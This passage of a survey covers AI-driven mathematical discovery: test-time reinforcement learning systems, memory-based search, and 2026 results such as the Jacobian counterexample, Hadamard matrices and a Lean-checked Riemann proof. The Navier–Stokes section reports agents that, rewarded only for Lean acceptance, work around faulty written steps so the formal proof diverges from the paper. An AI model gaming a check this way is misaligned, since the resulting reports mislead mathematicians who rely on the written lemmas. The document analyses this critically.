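Erdős #846 is a case of this kind. It asks about an infinite set of points in the plane in which every finite selection contains a fixed share of points with no three on a line. Must the whole set then be a union of finitely many sets with no three points on a line? Nexus built a counterexample from a network that joins every pair in an infinite list of numbers. The link between a and b becomes the point

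(a + b, a² + ab + b²)

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 give the points (3, 7), (4, 13) and (5, 19), which lie on a line of slope 6. Any three links that form a triangle give three points on a line. If the numbers in the list grow fast enough, no other three links give points on a line.

The rest follows from known facts about networks. Any n links include at least n/2 that form no triangle, so any n points include at least n/2 with no three on a line. But in any division of all the links into finitely many groups, some group contains a triangle by Ramsey's theorem, so the corresponding points include three on a line.

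An internal model at OpenAI found the same result independently. Readers of Bloom's site then pointed out that it also follows from an argument by the mathematicians Reiher, Rödl and Sales. That argument was already in the literature, although the catalogue still listed the problem as open.

In #12, which has two parts, Erdős and András Sárközy asked in 1970 how dense an infinite set can be if no member divides the sum of two larger ones. Several mathematicians had published partial results before DeepMind released the Nexus proofs. After the release, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both parts. Nobody seems to have noticed this in 56 years, so the theorem was new, although the method was already known.

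Checks for earlier solutions to other Erdős problems solved by AI have had mixed results. Problem #397 turned out to be an old contest problem. People who searched the literature found no earlier solution to #728, which Aristotle proved in Lean. A search can miss a paper, so it is weaker evidence of novelty than Lean's check is of correctness, but it is the only kind of evidence available for novelty.

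## Reinforcement learning on a single open problem

Two systems train a language model by reinforcement learning while it works on an unsolved problem. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Two months later, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presented TTT-Discover, which mainly uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Both are forms of test-time training, like AlphaProof's practice on variants of a theorem, but they train the model on the target problem itself. They test the narrowing thesis more directly than the earlier systems do, because they use an automatic check to update the model's weights on problems whose best answer is unknown.

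### One round of training

TTT-Discover treats one problem as the entire training environment. It keeps a store of candidates, which for a mathematical problem are objects such as step functions, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks eight earlier candidates as starting points.
2. For each one, the model writes 64 programs that try to improve it or build a better one.
3. The evaluator runs each program for up to ten minutes and scores the object it produces. An invalid object scores zero.
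4. The new candidates go into the store, and the training algorithm updates the weights once, using all 512 attempts.

A run costs about $500 and has 50 rounds, in which the model writes a total of 25,600 programs. Training changes only a small set of added weights and penalizes large departures from the model's original behaviour.

TTT-Discover chooses starting points by rating each candidate on the best result that has come from it, with a bonus for candidates it has rarely used. The formula resembles the one in AlphaProof Nexus. Because the rating uses the best result instead of the average, a candidate with one excellent descendant and sixty poor ones still rates highly.

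ThetaEvolve uses the same idea with more conventional methods. It trains with GRPO and stores up to 10,000 programs in an evolutionary database like AlphaEvolve's. It also gives a negative score to any answer that repeats a stored program, since the model could otherwise earn a high reward by copying the best one.

### Average reward and best result

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which makes sense for a model that will answer many questions. A search for a record needs only one excellent result, however bad the other attempts are. TTT-Discover therefore uses an entropic objective, which *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes in the form

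(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the score, E is the average over the model's attempts and β controls how much the highest scores count. As β approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average. As β grows without limit, it approaches the maximum.

For example, suppose that policy A always scores 0.8, while policy B scores 1.0 once in a hundred tries and 0.5 otherwise. (A policy is a model's way of choosing what to write.) The average is 0.8 for A and 0.505 for B, so ordinary training prefers A. With β = 30, the objective is still 0.80 for A. For B, the average inside the logarithm is

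0.01 · e^30 + 0.99 · e^15

The first term is about 107 billion and the second about 3 million, so the rare successes account for almost the entire sum. The logarithm of the sum is about 25.4, and dividing by 30 gives 0.85. B now has the higher objective value, as it does for any β above about 23.

No single β works well for a whole run. Early on, a large β lets a few lucky results dominate the updates. Near the record, scores differ so little that a small β gives them nearly equal weights. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting point. It raises β until the attempts' weights reach a fixed level of inequality, about the same as if half of the attempts shared all the weight equally.

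For example, if four attempts score 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the mean is 0.825, so training on the average makes both 0.9 attempts more likely. The entropic rule sets β to about 19. In its simplest form, without the method's further corrections, it gives the best attempt an advantage of +2.1, each 0.9 attempt −0.55 and the worst −1. Training therefore makes good answers less likely when they fall short of the best. When a group has only two different scores, both rules push in the same direction and differ only in strength, so the entropic rule matters most when scores are graded.

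### Results on open problems

The Erdős minimum overlap problem dates from 1955. The goal is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets A and B of equal size so that the most common difference a − b, with a in A and b in B, occurs as few times as possible. For n = 2, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four distinct differences, so the minimum is 1.

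For large n, the minimum is close to c · n for some constant c. A step function that gives the share of A in each stretch of numbers proves an upper bound on c, which a program can easily compute. The best step function found by a person had 51 steps and gave a bound of 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924 with 95 steps, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876 with an asymmetric function of 600 steps.

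The first autocorrelation inequality concerns nonnegative functions on an interval of length 1/2. The aim is to minimize the maximum of the function's convolution with itself, divided by the square of the function's integral. A constant function gives a ratio of 2, and the best human construction gives 1.5097. The second inequality is the flat-block problem on which AlphaEvolve reached 0.961.

TTT-Discover also wrote kernels for a past programming competition. The task was triangular matrix multiplication, an operation in the protein-folding program AlphaFold, and the score was the running time on an Nvidia H100 chip.

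| Problem | Best earlier result | 25,600 independent samples, frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Kernel running time in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

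TTT-Discover set two mathematical records and missed a third. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted, which answers the question about selection that Davis raised over FunSearch. On circle packing, where the aim is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest sum of radii, TTT-Discover only matched the best known value of 2.635983. In a second kernel competition, its programs were no better than the best human entry.

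The mathematical gains are very small. The best proven lower bound for the Erdős constant is 0.379005, so TTT-Discover closed about 2.5% of the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds, which is still 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the same problem. The kernel gain is proportionally much larger. The program was 15% faster than the best human entry on the H100 and about twice as fast on the older A100, although runs were timed only on the H100 during training. According to the competition's organisers, the program used much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better. They also warned that its use of low-precision numbers, which the rules allowed, might cause errors in full applications.

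The programs for the first autocorrelation inequality improved in stages. The model began with gradient methods, then turned to linear programming, which earlier mathematicians had also used. It made its last gains by concentrating on the few places where the convolution was close to its peak. This was again a new combination of standard methods. The researchers gave no advice during the run, unlike the AlphaEvolve team, which had suggested some of the methods.

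ThetaEvolve's records are less impressive. It reached its bound of 1.50313 for the first autocorrelation inequality by slightly changing AlphaEvolve's solution. With a weaker starting program, it reached 1.5068, which beat the human record but not AlphaEvolve's. Wang and colleagues also claim a record for circle packing, 2.63598308 compared with ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598283. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the same value, to six decimals, for AlphaEvolve's later work, so the record may not have been new.

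### The same model without training

TTT-Discover both trains the model and reuses earlier candidates, so its results alone don't show that training was necessary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects of training and reuse on the kernel task. Every version used the same model and generated 25,600 programs.

| Training | Starting point | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
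| Entropic objective, adjustable β | earlier candidates | 1,203 |
| Entropic objective, fixed β | earlier candidates | 1,484 |
| Average reward | earlier candidates | 1,986 |
| None (frozen weights) | earlier candidates | 2,061 |
| Entropic objective, adjustable β | always from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | always from scratch | 5,329 |
| None (frozen weights) | always from scratch | 5,352 |

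(These times come from the researchers' own evaluator, so the complete system's time differs slightly from its official result.)

Among the versions that reused candidates, the full training method cut the best time by 42% compared with frozen weights, from 2,061 to 1,203. Training on the average reward cut it by only 4%, so the choice of objective mattered a great deal. Without earlier candidates to build on, training made almost no difference. The table gives one result per version, so the small differences are unreliable, but the 42% cut is probably too large to be luck. Only the complete system and a variant with a simpler rule for choosing candidates beat the best human time.

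Wang and colleagues compared trained and frozen models over three runs each, again with 512 programs per round. The table shows average results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The goal of the determinant task is to find a 29 × 29 matrix of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant. The third autocorrelation inequality is a version of the first that also allows negative values.

| Problem | Frozen, 65 rounds | Frozen, 100 rounds | Trained, 65 rounds |
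|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63542 | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9411 | 0.9418 | 0.9444 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5498 | 1.5491 | 1.5210 |
| Determinant, scaled (higher) | 0.5500 | 0.5515 | 0.5696 |

The trained model did better than the frozen model on all four problems, even when the frozen model had 50% more attempts. On circle packing, the difference was larger with a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model. It averaged 2.35 after 200 rounds with training and 2.03 without, and the frozen model reached only 2.10 after 600 rounds. On the determinant task, however, the frozen model averaged slightly higher than the trained one when it had three times as many attempts.

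Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model had merely learned to format its edits correctly. When they rewarded it for valid edits regardless of score, it did no better than the frozen model. Training from a fixed starting program did worse than searching with frozen weights. Their explanation is that a single attempt almost never turns a simple program into an advanced one, so the model has to learn from a chain of small improvements.

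These comparisons match the number of samples, which is fairer than AlphaProof's comparison of unequal budgets. But they don't match total compute, as *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) points out, because training uses extra compute. A frozen model given the same total could make more attempts.

### Memory instead of training

A frozen model can also learn from a search if its prompts include what it has found out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced the training in both systems with a written memory. One part holds practical lessons, such as what made earlier programs fail. The other holds ideas that improved a score. The model updates both as the search proceeds, and before writing new programs it picks ideas from the memory and adapts them to the current candidate. With gpt-oss-120b, this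 gave better results than training:

| Problem | Frozen | Trained | Frozen with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50275 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |

In tests with a smaller model, the memory version used 83% to 85% less computation than training, even counting the calls that maintain the memory. Combining memory with training gave worse results than memory alone on both problems Liu and colleagues tried.

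The comparison has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues took the figures for the trained models from the original papers instead of repeating the runs. The memory version also made extra model calls beyond its 25,600 attempts. Results also vary between single runs. On the Erdős problem, their frozen model reached 0.380945 when it could build on earlier candidates, while the same model reached 0.380906 with independent samples in the TTT-Discover experiments. That difference is larger than the gain from independent sampling to training, so the ranking on this problem is uncertain.

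*HarnessTTT* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to propose improvements to the solver's harness, which is the tools and control loop around it. On two tasks, with equal numbers of attempts, training the proposer gave better final scores than training the solver or adding an analysis of earlier results to the proposer's prompt. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model, which gives strategic advice to a frozen gpt-oss-120b that writes the solutions. This scored 83.19 on a task with polyominoes (shapes made of unit squares), while TTT-Discover scored 83.72 by training the large model itself.

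TTT-Discover optimised a language model's weights against an automatic check and found mathematical objects better than any known before. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the narrowing thesis, even if another method works better. But the Erdős result doesn't show that training let the model find things it couldn't find before, because independent samples from the frozen model had already beaten AlphaEvolve's bound, and the frozen model with a memory beat the trained one. The kernel result is better evidence that training extends what a model can find in practice, though nobody seems to have tested the frozen model with a memory on that task.

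Other systems soon improved the records. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and discuss them. By May 2026, agents there had lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380871 and the first autocorrelation bound from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609. The paper also mentions another system, SimpleTES, which reached 0.380868 on the Erdős problem.

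### Narrowing within one problem

Rewarding only the best attempts might quickly narrow the range of solutions a model tries. *CURIO* (2026) warns that training can concentrate the model on the constructions that currently score best, so it stops trying others that score poorly at first but would have led to better results. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* found something similar with plain GRPO on a code-writing task, where performance peaked after one or two updates and then fell. That experiment had only 320 attempts and aimed at good performance on a small budget, so it doesn't contradict TTT-Discover's results after 50 updates.

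TTT-Discover can tolerate some narrowing because the store keeps candidates that the model would no longer produce, and the bonus for rarely used candidates brings the search back to neglected ones. If the final model can write only one kind of program, the result does not suffer, since the researchers need the best object and will not use the model again. Such narrowing would matter a great deal in a model meant for general use. Neither team measured pass@k on other problems before and after training, so the weak form of the narrowing thesis may well be true of these models.

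ThetaEvolve provides some evidence that part of what a model learns from one problem transfers to others. Wang and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 rounds of training on circle packing, froze it and used it on other problems from the same collection. On average it did much better than the original model, and it often did as well as a model trained on the new problem. All these problems involve improving a numerical program step by step, so the model may have learned to do that more generally. The test doesn't show whether it got worse at other kinds of tasks.

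### Problems without partial credit

Both systems need a score that distinguishes slightly better candidates from slightly worse ones, which Lean's kernel doesn't provide. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call an extension to binary or rarely positive rewards the most important direction for future work. AlphaProof handles such rewards by practising on easier variants. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a teacher model instead supplies a few worked solutions.

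The method repeats three stages three times. First, the model attempts each training problem 256 times, which identifies the problems it solves easily, rarely or never. Then it trains on 20 to 43 teacher solutions to problems near the limit of what it can solve. Finally, it trains with GRPO on problems whose difficulty suits its current ability.

A few solutions can help because even a small chance of success restores the training signal. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If the teacher's examples raise the chance to 5%, about a third of groups contain both a success and a failure, and GRPO can learn from those.

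The experiments used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of competition problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, an original model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, and the trained model solved 226 of these. The totals imply that in 38 other cases the trained model failed a problem the original could solve, so gains outnumbered losses by about six to one. For the ProRL model in *The Invisible Leash?*, losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

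Individual results differ widely from the averages. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24 points, slightly more than the curriculum did, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 by 18 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a result by more than 3 points.

Some scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model behind ThetaEvolve's best results, solved only 17% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. The set-up may have cut off its long answers, a problem Yang found in other pass@k comparisons. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to write answers that fit within the length limit.

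The curriculum results weaken the case that a model trained with RLVR must stay within its original range, but they don't show that reinforcement learning alone can take it further. The teacher's solutions bring in outside knowledge, as distillation does, and none of the experiments tested those solutions without reinforcement learning. The method also needs a teacher that can solve problems close to the model's limit. For an open problem, a teacher could solve easier related problems, but not the problem itself.

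## General models with machine-checked results in 2026

The systems described so far put a verifier inside the search. In 2026, general-purpose language models began to produce new mathematics too. Some worked in conversation with a mathematician, and others in large runs with many copies of the model. The developers have mostly not said whether the models tested their ideas against a program as they worked. But a machine could check several of the results afterwards, and these checks ranged from a few lines of algebra to 17 million lines of Lean.

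### A map that sends three points to one

A polynomial map takes n numbers and returns n numbers, each a polynomial in the inputs. Its Jacobian matrix contains the partial derivatives of the outputs. The map sends nearby points to different places wherever the determinant of this matrix is not zero. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The one-variable case is easy, because the graph of a polynomial with a constant derivative is a straight line.

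On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map has these three outputs:

- f1 = (1 + xy)³ · z + y² · (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- f2 = y + 3x · (1 + xy)² · z + 3xy² · (4 + 3xy)
- f3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

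The points are easy to check by hand. At the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first output is −1/8 · 13/2 + 9/4 · 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. The determinant takes longer. Where x = 0, the partial derivatives of f3 are 2, 0 and 0, and the determinant reduces to 2 · (8y · 0 − 1 · 1) = −2. Checking other values of x requires expanding the whole determinant, and everything except the −2 cancels.

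Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the counterexample had passed a check in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) repeated the check in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their file, *Theory Jacobian_Counterexample*, differentiates the polynomials inside Isabelle, so the proof doesn't rely on the output of a computer algebra program. They also proved that the map has no polynomial inverse and that counterexamples exist in every dimension from three up. The higher-dimensional counterexamples add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

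The Jacobian conjecture remains open in two variables. Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts care mostly about this case. Computations have confirmed the two-variable case for polynomials up to degree 100, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

### Explaining the map

Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathematicians offered an explanation within days. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, begins by explaining why brute force would probably not have found the map. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have at most 360 coefficients in total, but their Jacobian determinant could have degree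 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients would have to be zero.

Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et² to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L, so three pairs (L, Q) have the same product. To exclude trivial variants such as (2L, Q/2), Tao requires the resultant, a²e − abd + b²c, to equal 1. The resultant is zero when L and Q have a common root, so this condition also ensures that they don't have one. After a small change to L and Q, it is therefore still clear which root of the cubic came from L. So multiplication is locally invertible, even though three separate pairs give the same cubic.

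These pairs have four degrees of freedom. Tao keeps only those whose product has the coefficient 1 in front of s²t, which leaves three. A calculation then shows that three free coordinates describe all the remaining pairs, with polynomial formulas in both directions. Tao calls this step a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In these coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, up to trivial changes. The three points that it merges correspond to the three ways of splitting the cubic s²t − t³/4:

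| Point | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

Other mathematicians soon extended the result. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructed maps that send arbitrarily many points to the same point, with some help from Claude Fable 5. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the guess that one output might be x + x²y + x³z and arrives at essentially the original counterexample. That derivation came after the answer was public, but it suggests that the counterexample could have been found with existing methods.

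### Hadamard matrices

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their positions. If one multiplies two such rows entry by entry and adds up the products, the total is zero. For n rows, the whole definition fits into one equation,

HHᵀ = nI

where Hᵀ is H with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For example, the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) form a Hadamard matrix of order 4.

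The order of a Hadamard matrix must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every multiple of 4. They found one of order 268 in 1985 and one of order 428 in 2005, which left 668 as the smallest open case. On 12 August 2026, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, with help from Claude, announced matrices for 668 and the other eleven open orders below 2,000.

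Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026) confirmed all twelve in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*. For order 668, the check compares 222,778 pairs of rows and needs about 150 million multiplications of +1s and −1s, which a laptop can do easily. Finding the matrix is much harder, since there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid.

The announcement consists of the matrices, packed into a string of signs, and a short program that unpacks them. It doesn't describe the search. Egan and colleagues therefore analysed the matrices and found that all of them use a template Goethals and Seidel published decades earlier, sometimes with a border of extra rows and columns. The template builds each matrix from four much shorter sequences. For order 668, each sequence has 166 signs, so the search had to choose 664 signs.

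With the border used for order 668, the autocorrelations of the four sequences must add up to −4 at every shift except zero. A sequence's autocorrelation at shift s is the sum of the products of each entry and the entry s places later, wrapping around at the end. For example, the sequences (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, −1) have autocorrelations of 2, −2, −2 and −2 at shift 1, which add up to −4, and the template turns them into a Hadamard matrix of order 12.

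Some of the matrices give clues to how the search worked. At order 1,964, each sequence has 491 signs, but a symmetry leaves only 71 free choices per sequence. This matrix and four others also use sequences whose strength is spread unusually evenly over all frequencies. Egan and colleagues estimate that at most one in 2^57 solutions with the same symmetry would be this even by chance, so the search probably looked only at such sequences. The matrix of order 668 has no such symmetry and its sequences aren't unusually even, so it remains unclear how the search found it.

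Egan and colleagues went on to construct Hadamard matrices of sixteen more orders below 10,000. The smallest open order is now 2,396.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would give precise information about how the prime numbers are distributed.

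On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line per second. The hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, so a single map or matrix would not have been enough to prove it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that they had checked the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the communities' joint statement, which Mint (2026) quotes at length. It reads in part: "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct".

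One danger is a bug in the checker. The communities ran Lean's official kernel, two other checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and third-party checkers written in several programming languages. Formal proofs show that con-leche and con-ron can't accept an incorrect proof. According to the Hindustan Times, checkers written in different languages are unlikely to share a bug.

The file itself can also be a danger, because Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program might interfere with the check. The communities therefore exported the proof to a format that contains no executable code and gave the checkers that version.

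The final theorem also has to state the Riemann hypothesis correctly. A version that didn't exclude −2, −4 and −6 would be false, and one with a faulty definition of the zeta function might be easy to prove. People can check this, because the theorem and its definitions are tiny compared with the proof. The library's only direct dependency is Mathlib, which already defines the zeta function and the hypothesis. The joint statement certifies that "both the statement and the proof" are correct, and Mathlib's maintainers are well placed to judge. But it isn't clear from the passages Mint quotes whether the theorem matches Mathlib's version word for word.

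They don't list the proof's axioms either. A Lean user can declare any statement an axiom, including the theorem to be proved, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it. Lean can print the axioms behind a theorem on request, so experts are unlikely to have certified the proof without checking them.

All this makes the theorem very likely to be true, but nobody has explained why it is true in a way other mathematicians can follow. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. His work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. Explaining the Jacobian counterexample took only days, but that counterexample fits into three lines.

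The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Mint's report, published just after the check, mentions the prize but no decision by the institute.

### A proof that mathematicians read

In May 2026, an internal model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Erdős with a proof in ordinary language, and mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every positive ε. The model proved that for some fixed positive ε there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. An evaluator could count the unit distances in one set, but no finite number of sets would disprove the conjecture.

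Erdős's examples were square grids. In a grid of whole-number points, 12 steps have length exactly 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these steps into unit distances. Larger numbers with more factors give more such steps, but using them requires the grid to grow so fast that the gain stays below any fixed power of n.

The model replaced the whole-number grid with grids from number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. In suitable fields, a single prime such as 101 splits into more factors as the degree rises, so the number of steps of length 1 grows exponentially with the degree. The number of points also grows exponentially, and much faster, but the number of unit distances per point stays above a fixed, very small power of the number of points, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Alon, Bloom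 and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the new step was to let the degree grow. The construction of the fields and the method for finding the steps were already in the literature in some form. The idea seems to have come up in the model's written reasoning, which includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look."

The nine authors, who include Timothy Gowers and Thomas Bloom, report that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The authors checked and simplified the proof, then published a shorter version, in which ε is about 6 · 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, another of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, as Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. The best upper bound is still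 n^(4/3).

Lean checks came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal version, and a separate prover, Aleph, produced one of about 33,000 lines. Both assume two published theorems about number fields without proving them in Lean, so the Lean proofs are conditional on those theorems. This gap is small, since people compared the two statements with their sources for the first version.

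### 722 manuscripts

Nine experts can read one important proof, but they can't keep up with hundreds. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with no human authors, produced by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Liu, about half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

Seventeen out of 722 is 2.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because few people could have read much of the collection in so short a time. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI agent that checks proofs, found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Liu helped develop OSVerify and doesn't explain how the eleven were chosen, so this result is weak evidence about the other manuscripts.

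Some of the claims would be milestones if correct, such as a strong result on Kakeya sets in four-dimensional space. Half of the claims are unverified, and until someone checks them, they are not evidence that AI systems can go beyond known mathematics.

### A formal proof that differs from the written one

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's prize problem has no such force. A large group of AI agents produced a written proof and a Lean version of about 230,000 lines.

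Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that Lean has established the theorem. They object that the Lean version uses a different argument from the written proof in places, and so doesn't confirm the written proof. Liu cites this paper but describes a different dispute, over whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

Their simplest example, which isn't from OpenAI's work, uses the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. It is never negative for x ≥ −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, based on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factorisation, so Lean accepted it even though the original proof was wrong.

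Bastounis and colleagues compared the written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean version in detail and found two mismatches. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. The other mismatch is in an estimate of the effect of pressure, where both the bound and the argument for it differ. They don't claim that either written step is wrong.

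The cause is how the agents measure success. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the theorem, an agent that reaches a faulty step in the written proof has an incentive to work around it. This does no harm to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to mathematicians who want to use a lemma from the paper in their own work, because Lean may never have checked that lemma as written.

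On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof of breakdown without an outside force, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. According to Liu, nobody had yet checked it independently, and the numerical part of the proof had not been released.

### What the developers have not disclosed

Alpöge, who was involved in the Jacobian, Hadamard and Riemann results, works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time of the Riemann announcement. The independent checks mean nobody has to take his word for the mathematics. But most of what is known about how the results came about, including how much Claude contributed, comes from him or Anthropic. The same is true of OpenAI and its results.

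The human contribution seems to have varied widely. OpenAI's model found its unit-distance proof in one attempt, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude for months before the Riemann proof. In the Jacobian case, Mathew suggested the question, and Alpöge had spent a decade on computational problems of this kind. It is not publicly known how he and the model divided the work or how many other problems they tried without success.

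Another open question, which Lean can't settle, is what the models had already seen. In August, OpenAI released ten results, all with Lean proofs. Liu writes that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

General models of this kind usually go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If that training helped produce the new theorems, they count against the strong form of the narrowing thesis. But the companies have not published the details of the training, and nobody outside them can compare these models with their base models on the same problems. The weak form of the thesis, that the training makes a model lose some solutions, therefore remains untested for the models behind the most striking results.

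## What the verifiers have in common, and which features mattered

The table compares the main cases, with ordinary RLVR on competition problems in the first row for contrast. The last column shows whether the verifier's verdicts changed the model's weights.

| Case | Stored answer? | Verdict | Exact? | Cost of one check | Source of the problem statement | Weights trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
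| RLVR on competition problems | yes | yes/no | for the answer, not the reasoning | almost nothing | contest setters | yes |
| FunSearch, cap sets | no | score | yes | up to 30 seconds | the researchers | no |
| AlphaEvolve, mathematics | no | score | mostly | up to about 100 compute-hours | the researchers | no |
| AlphaEvolve, data centres | no | score | no | a replay of past workloads | the researchers | no |
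| AlphaProof | no | yes/no | yes | one Lean run per step | Gemini for practice, people for the Olympiad | yes |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | no | yes/no, plus a model's ranking of drafts | yes, except the ranking | one Lean run per edit | contributors to an open collection | no |
| TTT-Discover, mathematics | no | score | yes, apart from rounding | up to ten minutes | the researchers | yes |
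| Jacobian counterexample | no | yes/no | yes | a page of algebra | Keller, 1939 | not disclosed |
| Unit-distance proof | no automatic verifier | expert opinion | no | experts' reading time | Erdős, 1946 | not during the attempt |

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the problems they chose as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve", and the same is true of the other open problems in the table. Experts soon confirmed even the unit-distance proof, though nobody had found one in 80 years.

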